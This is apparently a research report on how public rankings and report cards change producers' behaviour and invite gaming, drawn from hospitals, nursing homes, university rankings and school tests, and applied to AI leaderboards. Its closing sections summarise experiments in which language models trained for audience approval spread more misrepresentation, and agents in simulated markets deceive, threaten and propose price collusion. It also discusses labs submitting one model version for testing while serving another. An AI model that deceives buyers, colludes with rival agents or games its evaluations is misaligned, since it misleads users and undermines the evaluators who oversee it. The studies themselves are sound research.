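Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed New York's hospitals for longer, from 1991 to 1999. The state flagged hospitals whose mortality was significantly above or below average. In the year after a first flag for high mortality, a hospital's adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 points, a large drop given that these hospitals had averaged 3.8% before the flag. The improvement lasted about three years. Some of it was probably luck, since a hospital can be flagged after an unusually bad year and then return to normal. But death rates at hospitals flagged for low mortality rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points afterward, which suggests that luck doesn't explain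 all of the improvement.

Cutler and colleagues also found no drop in severely ill patients at the flagged hospitals. This is weaker evidence against patient selection than it looks, because they compared New York hospitals with each other. If every surgeon in the state had become warier of sick patients, flagged and unflagged hospitals would have changed together, and the comparison would not have shown it. The report cards quite possibly made the worst hospitals safer while making surgeons across the state more cautious about which patients they accepted.

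More recent work hasn't settled how large each effect is. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) review publications from 2000 onwards and report modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of high-risk cases and less willingness to try new techniques. Their narrative review does not give a pooled estimate or formally grade the studies.

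### Whether scores move patients

The worry about leaderboards starts from the assumption that a higher rank brings customers. Cutler and colleagues found that in New York, a high-mortality flag reduced a hospital's bypass volume by about five patients a month over the following year, or 10% of an average hospital's volume, while a low-mortality flag brought no detectable gain. The patients lost after a high-mortality flag were the less severely ill ones, who have more time to shop around, so patients or their cardiologists were probably the ones avoiding the hospital.

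Most patients may never have looked at the scores. Ashish Jha, a Harvard researcher who studied 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002, said there was "no real evidence" that patients used them to choose a better hospital, even though choosing a top performer would have dramatically cut their risk of dying, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*. But surgeons with poor results were more likely to leave the profession, so scores can evidently change what producers do even when customers mostly ignore them.

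A numbered list may attract more attention than a state's statistical report. Pope (2009) found that hospitals drew more patients when their rank improved on the "best hospitals" lists in *U.S. News & World Report*. Those lists resemble an AI leaderboard more closely than New York's flags do, because they rank the hospitals and readers can quickly see which is first.

### Reported and unreported care in nursing homes

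Surgeons could improve their scores by choosing patients, so nursing homes are a better test of whether producers shift effort as the multitasking model predicts. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing quality measures for homes in six states, and in November it extended the scheme nationwide. The measures included the share of residents who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities.

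Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the reported aspects of care and got worse on the unreported ones, with no sign that homes had put less into quality overall. This pattern would be expected if managers moved a fixed amount of staff time towards the aspects the public could see. Lu also found that demand became sensitive to the published measures, which gave homes a commercial reason to make that shift.

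A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, examines more closely which care suffered. It uses data on 5,434 homes that government inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Some homes were inspected before April and others after, so Lu could compare the change in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere.

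Results on the published measures were mixed but mostly positive. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%, and fewer residents were confined to bed. Three other measures barely changed, perhaps because they are hard to improve. Good nursing can't, for example, restore independence to someone who can no longer move. Total citations, meanwhile, rose by 1.2 per inspection.

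The extra citations were mostly for residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Citations for unreported clinical care hardly changed. Lu's explanation is that clinical tasks have a lot in common, so work on a published measure can also help with an unpublished one and offset the loss of staff time. Quality of life and administration also lose staff time, but they don't benefit from the work on published measures. In the two-task model, $k$ is close to zero for unreported clinical care and positive for quality of life and administration.

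Nonprofit homes responded just as strongly as commercial ones. They had fewer citations to begin with, so a charitable mission may well have kept their standards higher, but it didn't stop them from shifting effort once the government published some measures of quality and not others. Lu doesn't call this a loss overall. If the published measures are the ones that matter most for residents' health, moving effort towards them could be a good use of limited staff.

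Other researchers studying the same scheme got different results. Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) followed homes before and after publication and found that unreported care improved on average. It improved most at homes that scored well on the published measures, and stayed the same or declined at low-scoring homes. *Does information matter?*, another study built on the staggered start, covers 1999 to 2005 and found that publication was generally unrelated to either quality or demand.

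 Homes with more local competitors did improve more than homes with few.

Much of this disagreement could come from differences in what the researchers measured. Lu found declines in quality of life and administration, but almost none in unreported clinical care. A study of clinical measures alone would miss those declines, and might even pick up the benefit to related tasks. Averages can also hide differences between strong homes, which had resources to spare, and weak ones, which had to take staff time from other work.

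The studies also use different comparisons. Following the same homes over time removes lasting differences between them, but any general improvement in nursing care during those years will look like an effect of publication. Lu addresses that problem by comparing the pilot states with other states. But there were only six pilot states and a few months of inspections, and inspectors in those states may have become stricter when the scheme drew attention to nursing homes. The evidence therefore supports a short-run shift away from some unreported work, but doesn't show that unreported care declined everywhere or permanently.

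### Scores that producers can influence

Nursing homes supply some of the data behind their own public ratings. Konetzka, Davila and colleagues (2022), in *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, note that the reported share of residents suffering adverse outcomes fell dramatically after the government's comparison website began publishing it. They question how far to trust the scores of homes that do well on self-reported data but badly on inspections. *Under pressure* (2019) tested whether insufficient or ineffective hiring could explain a lack of improvement in nursing homes and found little evidence of either. False reporting remained a strong possibility, though the researchers had no direct evidence of it.

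Bevan and Hood (2006) describe how some English hospitals and ambulance services met government targets by changing recorded times or delaying the start of the measured wait. Ambulance staff "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Patients waited in ambulances outside emergency departments until the hospital was confident of treating them within four hours of entry.

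Outside inspections make false records harder to keep up, but providers can still prepare for the visit. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection on several important aspects of care, and that nearly all of the response disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The resulting ratings probably overstate the quality of care that residents normally get, but they still predict which homes are better than others, presumably because good homes also prepare well.

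### What carries over to AI labs

Labs have no patients to turn away, so the mechanism that hurt the sickest heart patients has no direct counterpart in AI. But labs choose which version of a model to submit for testing and which results to publish, and either choice can raise a score without improving what users get. Dranove and colleagues avoided a similar problem by studying patients whom hospitals couldn't select. For AI, the nearest equivalent is for outsiders to test the version the public uses, on tests the lab didn't pick.

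The nursing home results apply more directly to AI labs. They fit the prediction that pressure to rank highly does the least harm to behavior that depends on the same engineering as capability, such as an agent's care with files. Lu could detect the shift in effort only because inspectors were already checking the unreported aspects of quality before the scores were published. A comparable study of AI would need similar records of how models behave.

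Nursing home staff have to provide good care anew every day, and they can relax when the inspectors leave. But a released model stays the same until the lab changes it, so good conduct trained into it doesn't fade when testing ends. The risk is that the lab tests one version and serves another, or later updates the model without retesting it.

New York's experience also suggests that the effect of a public score depends on what it measures. The hospitals that improved most were those the state had publicly identified as having too many deaths, an outcome patients care about a great deal. A capability leaderboard puts no such pressure on a lab whose model behaves badly, because the model can rank first with no warning about its behavior.

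## University rankings and school test scores

New York's hospital report cards published a single outcome, the death rate. University rankings are closer to an AI index, because the publisher combines many measures into one rank. The best known come from *U.S. News & World Report*, which began ranking American colleges in the 1980s and later added law, medical and business schools.

### What rankings changed in law schools

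The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how these tables affected American law schools in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Their main evidence is long interviews with deans, admissions officers and other staff. They had done about 170 by 2013 (University of Iowa Obermann Center, 2013). Some deans who avoided the subject in public talked to them anonymously, according to Inside Higher Ed.

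For much of that period, reputation surveys made up 40% of a law school's score. Admissions figures, mainly entrants' test scores and grades, made up 25%. Graduates' jobs and bar exam results counted for 20%, and spending and staffing for 15%.

Espeland and Sauder found that law schools moved money and effort towards what the rankings measured. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high scores on the law school admission test, whether or not they needed help, and printed glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation surveys. Careers staff spent much of their time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students and approaching employers.

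Some changes did not improve education. Schools steered entrants with low test scores into part-time programmes because U.S. News counted only full-time students' scores at the time. Some encouraged professors to take leave in the spring because U.S. News counted teaching staff in the autumn.

Law schools got little credit for work outside the ranking formula, which had no item for giving working adults an evening route into law or training lawyers for a poor region. Admitting an applicant with a modest test score and an unusual career could hurt a school's ranking, because the formula counted the score but not the career.

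Interviews can't measure how large these shifts were. Staff may also blame rankings for decisions they would have made anyway, and there was no comparison group of unranked law schools. But moving a professor's leave to spring makes sense only as an attempt to raise a rank, since ordinary competition for students and donors wouldn't lead to it. The interviews therefore link this decision to the ranking itself, which statistics on hospital patients could not do.

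### Ranks and applications

If law school applicants behave like undergraduate applicants, law schools were right to think that they notice ranks. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that moving up one place in the U.S. News college rankings brought a college about 1% more applications. They found no effect of rank for colleges that U.S. News listed alphabetically, even though readers had the quality data and an explanation of how to calculate the ranks.

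This finding complicates the usual defence of rankings, which is that they inform applicants. A family can't visit hundreds of colleges, so a table of graduation rates and class sizes is useful. But applicants responded to a college's rank rather than to the figures behind it. They may have learned a little about quality, but the rankings also gave colleges a strong reason to care about differences of a single place, which mean almost nothing.

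The same might be true of AI leaderboards. If customers for AI models behave like college applicants, listing statistically tied models alphabetically, instead of by raw rank as Arena does, would remove much of the reward for a one-point lead. The effect could well be smaller for AI, since a company can try three models in an afternoon before choosing one, which applicants can't do with colleges.

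### False figures at Columbia and Temple

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking at 18th in 1988 and had climbed to second by the 2022 edition, tied with Harvard and MIT. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022) explains that 80% of the score was based on data that universities collected about themselves. To find out why Columbia had risen, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared its figures with what he could work out from its public records and its reports to the government.

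| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8%, for class size as a whole | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | (included above) | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8–11 |

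For class sizes, Thaddeus built a spreadsheet from Columbia's online course directory. He couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the percentages twice, once including all of them and once including none. The true figures should lie between the two results. For full-time staff, he found that Columbia had reported 173 part-time faculty outside medicine to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government.

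Thaddeus also argued that Columbia's reported spending on teaching included much of the $1.2 billion that its medical centre spends on patients. Every discrepancy he found favoured Columbia. That doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, and the university said it had miscalculated some of its figures.

He also makes a smaller point about what the measures leave out. Columbia College had 69 faculty members without the highest degree in their field, and one of them had won a Nobel Prize. A university that hired strictly to score well on faculty degrees would have turned that person away.

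Boyce, Columbia's provost, announced that the university would not submit data in 2022 while it reviewed its process. That September U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th, The Harvard Crimson reported. Columbia's teaching is very unlikely to have declined enough in a year to explain a 16-place drop. Thaddeus trusted the new rank no more than the old one, and told an interviewer that people should ignore "these bogus rankings", according to Fortune (2022). In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a suit by students who said the false data had led them to enroll. Stempel reported for Reuters that the settlement covered about 22,000 students, which works out to roughly $400 each before legal fees.

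A fraud at Temple University in Philadelphia gives a better idea than Columbia's case of how much a rise in the rankings can be worth. Moshe Porat, dean of its business school, and two colleagues gave U.S. News false figures on how many students had taken the standard admission test, how much work experience they had and how many studied part-time. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the results in *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* (2022). Temple's online MBA held first place from 2015 to 2018, and its part-time MBA rose from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017. Enrolment in both grew dramatically, which brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition.

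Temple's ranks rose because of false data, not better teaching, so its enrolment growth is unusually direct evidence that a high rank attracts customers. But this is only one school, and prosecutors did not need to estimate how fast enrolment would have grown otherwise. A jury convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. His two colleagues received probation, and the university paid millions in settlements, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported.

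### The boycotts of 2022–23

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had ranked first for decades, said it would stop supplying data to the magazine's rankings. Harvard Law School did the same that day, and dozens of other law schools followed over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula rewarded schools for giving scholarships to students with high test scores instead of students in need. It also treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships much as if they were unemployed. Harvard Medical School withdrew from the medical rankings in January 2023, and other leading medical schools did too.

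U.S. News kept ranking the law schools, because the American Bar Association, which accredits them, publishes most of the necessary data. But it changed the formula a great deal:

| Part of the law school score | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades, and acceptance rate | 21% | 10% |
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
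| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |

It also dropped spending per student and gave full credit for long-term fellowships that schools fund. Yale stayed first, now tied with Stanford.

The new formula puts more weight on results that students care about and less on who gets in, but schools still have an incentive to manipulate the figures. U.S. News had discounted school-funded jobs partly because some schools hired their own graduates to raise their employment rates. The new formula gives these jobs full credit, which makes the tactic attractive again for any school that can afford to fund long-term jobs. Sauder had seen this happen before. Earlier rules counted a job in a beauty salon the same as a job in a law firm, and when U.S. News and the bar association tightened the rules, schools looked for other ways around them. "It's a continual game," he said in an interview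 in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book.

U.S. News also changed its other rankings. In September 2023 it removed class size and faculty degrees from its undergraduate formula, two of the items Thaddeus had challenged Columbia on. Columbia had already withdrawn from the ranking by then, Time reported. In 2024 U.S. News stopped giving medical schools individual ranks and sorted them into four tiers. Luca and Smith's results suggest that this should reduce the influence of small differences within a tier, although it makes reaching a higher tier more valuable.

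The boycotts led the publisher to change what it measured, but it kept ranking the law schools. An AI lab is in much the same position, since anyone who can buy access to a model can test it and publish the score.

### Test scores in Chicago

Low school test scores carry stronger penalties than low university ranks, and researchers have tracked individual pupils. In 1996 Chicago's public school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Schools on probation that didn't improve risked closure. From 1997 pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

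In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes with both a large jump in scores that disappeared the next year and an improbable pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions near the end of the test. Honest classes rarely show both. By this method, 3.4% to 5.6% of classes had cheated on at least one test in a given year, depending on how strict the cutoffs were.

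The true share is probably higher, because the method missed most moderate cheating when Jacob and Levitt tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected the changes only 4% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The average gain for the whole city was 14.3.

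| Type of class | Gain on the official test | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On a retest that teachers couldn't tamper with, the gains of the suspected cheats mostly vanished, while those of the apparently good teachers held up. This supports both sides of the argument about test scores, since some teachers faked improvement and others achieved a great deal of it honestly.

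Cheating also rose where the new rules put teachers under pressure. Under Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, the average cheating rate on any one test was 1.1%. The two policies raised the rate by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points in classes well below average, while classes well above average showed no significant change. Chicago hadn't yet closed any elementary school under the new rules, so the threat of closure was enough to increase cheating.

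Honest teachers changed their priorities too. A school judged by its pass rate gains nothing by helping a pupil who is sure to pass, and little by helping one who will fail anyway. If the pass mark is 70, raising a pupil's score from 68 to 70 improves the pass rate, but raising another's from 40 to 60 does not. Neal and Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design* (2010), compared Chicago pupils before and after the 1996 reforms, and again around the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which brought similar rules nationwide. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and maths. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Teachers apparently chose which children to spend time on according to where the authorities had set the pass mark.

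### Avoiding failure and chasing a top rating in Texas

Higher test scores could come entirely from practising for the test. In Texas, the share of pupils passing the eighth-grade maths exam rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, but the exams also became easier. Some researchers who compared official tests with others that carried no penalties found real gains, while others found almost none.

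Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), avoided this problem by linking the records of 887,713 pupils who started ninth grade in Texas between 1995 and 1999 to data on their later college attendance and adult earnings. Texas rated each high school mainly by how many tenth-graders passed exams in reading, writing and maths. The rating depended on the weakest result in any large ethnic or income group, which was nearly always in maths. Local newspapers printed the ratings in full-page spreads.

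To avoid a "Low-Performing" rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000. To earn a "Recognized" rating, it needed 70% at first and 80% from 1998. Because the thresholds rose, the same school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores to work out which year groups had been at risk. They then compared those year groups with safe ones at the same school.

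Nearly all the effects on later life fell on pupils who had already failed an eighth-grade exam:

| Effect on these pupils | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No significant change |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
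| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only about 10% of these pupils attended a four-year college, so a change of 1.9 points is large. Deming and colleagues estimate that the benefit for all pupils at schools avoiding the low rating was around 1% of earnings at age 25, about as much as other research attributes to a year with a much better teacher. This is the best evidence that pressure to raise a published score can produce real learning. Pupils in these schools took more maths, including courses well beyond the level of the exam.

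Schools close to the higher rating could reach it more easily by moving weak pupils into special education, where pupils could take the exam without their results counting. Weak pupils in these schools became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education for the first time, more than double the usual rate. They no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they took less maths. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education status, the harm disappeared, which suggests that this reclassification caused most of it.

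The schools behaved so differently because those near the lower threshold would have had to exempt many more pupils to reach it. A school near the higher rating had 114 pupils in the year on average. If 75% were passing, it could reach 80% by exempting eight who would have failed. A school near the lower threshold had 212 pupils on average. If 40% were passing, it would have to exempt 24 to reach 45%. Moving that many children into special education is hard to arrange or explain, so it was easier to teach them more maths.

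### Minimum standards and competition for the top

The Texas case gives some support to setting a floor, a minimum standard that a product must meet whatever its other scores. But the two groups of schools differed in more than their targets. Those near the bottom were larger and poorer, and faced sanctions for failing, while those near the top could expect praise and a small bonus. If Texas had counted special education pupils, chasing the higher rating might have done no harm, though perhaps no good either.

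Any number of schools could earn the higher rating, Recognized, and one that reached 80% could stop worrying about it. A lab at the top of a leaderboard, however, can lose its place as soon as a rival improves. The law schools are a better guide to that kind of pressure, and their staff described an endless search for small advantages. Deming and colleagues also compared schools under more and less pressure within one system, so their results can't show whether Texas was better off with ratings than without them.

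Minimum standards can fail, as they did in Chicago, where cheating rose in the classes that struggled to meet them. Suppose a regulator required AI models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests in a test. A lab at 93% would have good reason to improve its model. A lab at 60% might look for a way to cheat, and a lab at 97% would gain nothing from going further. The closest parallel to special education would be a lab's freedom to choose which version of the model, or which kinds of request, the test covers.

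If the regulator can close those routes, a floor has an advantage in the two-task model over adding conduct to the ranking. In the earlier example with $k = 0.5$, moving a quarter of the 0.8 reward for capability to conduct raised conduct effort from zero to 0.4 but halved capability effort from 0.8 to 0.4. A floor that requires 0.4 of conduct effort doesn't change the reward for capability, so capability effort falls only to $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. Society gets the same conduct and gives up half as much capability. However, the regulator has to measure conduct well enough to know whether the lab has met the floor, and set the floor at a level that is neither trivial nor out of reach.

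## Controlled experiments on competition and careless behaviour

The Texas schools near the two thresholds differed in size and income as well as in the rating they were aiming for. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people or AI models to different conditions. But these experiments use artificial settings, such as a twenty-minute race between imaginary companies or a language model selling gadgets to simulated shoppers.

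### Safe and unsafe moves in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more per round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. That risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

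The payoffs made the choice hard. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single move carries a risk of only 10%, and the player can expect about 99 units.

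Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

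The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. For a player who was about level and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.192). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65% (95% confidence interval 56% to 73%).

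The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper is titled *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with a 0.296 decrease in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe (standard error 0.149, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. The pattern also reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. If the rival had played Safe, the coefficient on lead becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

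A second analysis, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, gives smaller or less certain results. The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148, p = 0.057), and the coefficient for a step of lead is −0.286 (standard error 0.155, p = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying between players may therefore be due to reckless players being paired with each other.

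### Comparing people with and without competition

Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary competition. Every pair raced for the same prize under the same rules, so nobody can tell from their data whether people would have played more safely without a rival.

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive condition and a control. They then randomly assigned people to 45 of these designs, and 18,123 completed the task. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus by reporting more than someone else. In another, participants received medals but no money for their rank in a typing task, then chose whether to add to or reduce other people's earnings.

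On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). A randomly chosen person in the condition without competition would behave better than a randomly chosen person in the condition with it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied widely between designs, even though the participants came from the same pool. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single experiment of this kind could plausibly find anything from a harm of 0.48 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.31. Results from designs that paid people for winning did not differ clearly from the rest, but there were too few designs to rule out a difference. The result of one race game or decoding task is therefore a poor guide to what competition does elsewhere.

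### Ranks with no money attached

A leaderboard adds public ranks to a market where firms already compete. Charness, Masclet and Villeval came closest to testing the effect of such ranks alone in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013, published in *Management Science* in 2014). They had 585 students in Rennes and Lyon decode numbers into letters in a laboratory, a deliberately boring task. Each student earned one euro per two-minute period however much they decoded, and could read a magazine instead.

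In the baseline, students saw only their own scores. In the ranking condition, they saw the scores of all three members of their group after each period. The computer then shuffled the groups, and new partners could see how often each person had come first or last. In two more conditions, students saw ranks in the same way but could also spend part of their wage to change the scores. In one they could buy fake output for themselves, and in the other they could remove output from someone else, at five cents per unit in both.

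| Condition | Units decoded per period | Average score after any changes |
|---|---|---|
| No ranks shown | 23.15 | 23.15 |
| Ranks shown | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| Ranks shown, fake output for sale | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Ranks shown, sabotage for sale | 25.51 | 25.09 |

Showing ranks raised output by a quarter, and the share of periods in which a student did nothing fell from 7.8% to 0.6%. Ranks can evidently make people work harder even when the extra effort earns them no money. If AI researchers are like these students, some would want first place on Arena even if it brought their company no customers.

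About 35% of students bought fake output at least once when they could, and about the same share sabotaged someone at least once. They did so only occasionally, with 15% buying fake output and 7% sabotaging in any one period. When Charness and colleagues added a gold medal for first place and a donkey hat for last, the share who sabotaged at least once rose to 51%, and 41% bought fake output at least once.

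Sabotage directly destroyed only about 0.4 units per person. Most of the lost output came from students working less when others could sabotage them, which cut decoding by more than three units. Fake output did not reduce students' work in this way. For AI, this suggests that inflated scores might make the ranking less accurate more than they reduce rivals' effort.

Charness and colleagues didn't let students who saw no ranks fake output or sabotage others, so they can't measure how much of the cheating the ranks caused. Some students may have cheated out of boredom. But the pattern fits a concern with rank, since students mostly sabotaged the person directly above them and spent more on both kinds of cheating when tied with someone. Students who worked harder also cheated more, up to a point, so cheating was not simply a substitute for effort.

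In a further test, students learned their rivals' scores only to within two units before deciding whether to sabotage them. Half sabotaged at least once, almost the same share as when students knew the exact scores. A lab preparing a release can similarly only estimate, in most cases, how its rivals' next models will score. The result gives little reason to hope that this uncertainty would make a lab less eager to move up a place.

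### Language models trained to win approval

People in these experiments knew that they were cheating. A language model can pick up bad conduct in training without anyone intending it, if the training rewards whatever an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method had four steps:

1. A model wrote two messages from the same source, such as two sales pitches from one product description.
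2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for false or harmful content. Its verdict matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

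The experiment also covered election statements based on candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The table shows results for the version that included the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation |
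|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Other harms rose too. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou count as a harm, went from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's election statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common with both models.

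The paper's abstract makes the trade look worse and tidier than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the social media pair comes from a single model and training method. The sales pair mixes two training methods, and the election pair mixes two training methods and two models. The harm percentages are also increases from low starting points. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches.

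Approval and deception didn't always rise together. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although it gained almost nothing in approval, and on social media Llama gained approval while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou reran the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The gains in approval were mostly as large as before or larger. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. A model can evidently become more persuasive without telling more lies, though some kinds of exaggeration appeared with both audiences.

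The comparison between trained and untrained models also can't isolate the effect of audience preference, because training a small model on its own messages could make it less accurate whichever messages the audience preferred. Training a second model on messages picked at random would separate the two effects. El and Zou checked the approval gains with real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales text over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the text more appealing, but not that buyers liked it because of the false claims.

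### Later experiments with AI agents

Later studies of related ideas have had mixed results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that favoured the business raised a model's rate of deception by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. That training ran for only 50 steps, so a longer run might have had a larger effect. Another form of training, which rewarded honest outcomes, reduced how often the model lied.

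Competition may affect behaviour even without further training. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which the researchers varied how many products the AI sellers had in common. Sellers with a distinctive product almost never made false claims, but such claims rose sharply when many sellers listed the same item. Of the later results, this is the most relevant to leaderboards, which encourage customers to treat models as versions of the same product and compare them on one number.

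More deception doesn't always help an agent win, however. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding for work deceived in most cases without being prompted to. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but did not help agents win single-round contests. In contests with several rounds, one group of models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions didn't mention honesty. Of the 2,583 emails the models exchanged, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they and other sellers agree on a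 price of $2.50 for standard snacks. The odds of a model sending a dishonest or threatening email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, much like the human players' replies to Unsafe moves. As in the race with human players, this is a correlation, and some simulations may have had more of these emails overall. The more profitable models did not behave worse.

### From players to companies

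The students' decoding task is the most informative of these designs about the leaderboard itself. Wages and rivals stayed the same while the display of ranks changed, so the display must have caused the extra work. But the comparison shows the display's effect only on effort, not on cheating.

The race game is weaker evidence about relative position than its title suggests. Players' positions depended on their own earlier moves, so a player who was ahead might have been a habitual risk-taker. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would have solved this problem. The rules also exempted losers from setbacks, so a player who was far behind could choose Unsafe with almost no risk. A lab in tenth place has no such exemption, because it can still harm its users and be sued by them.

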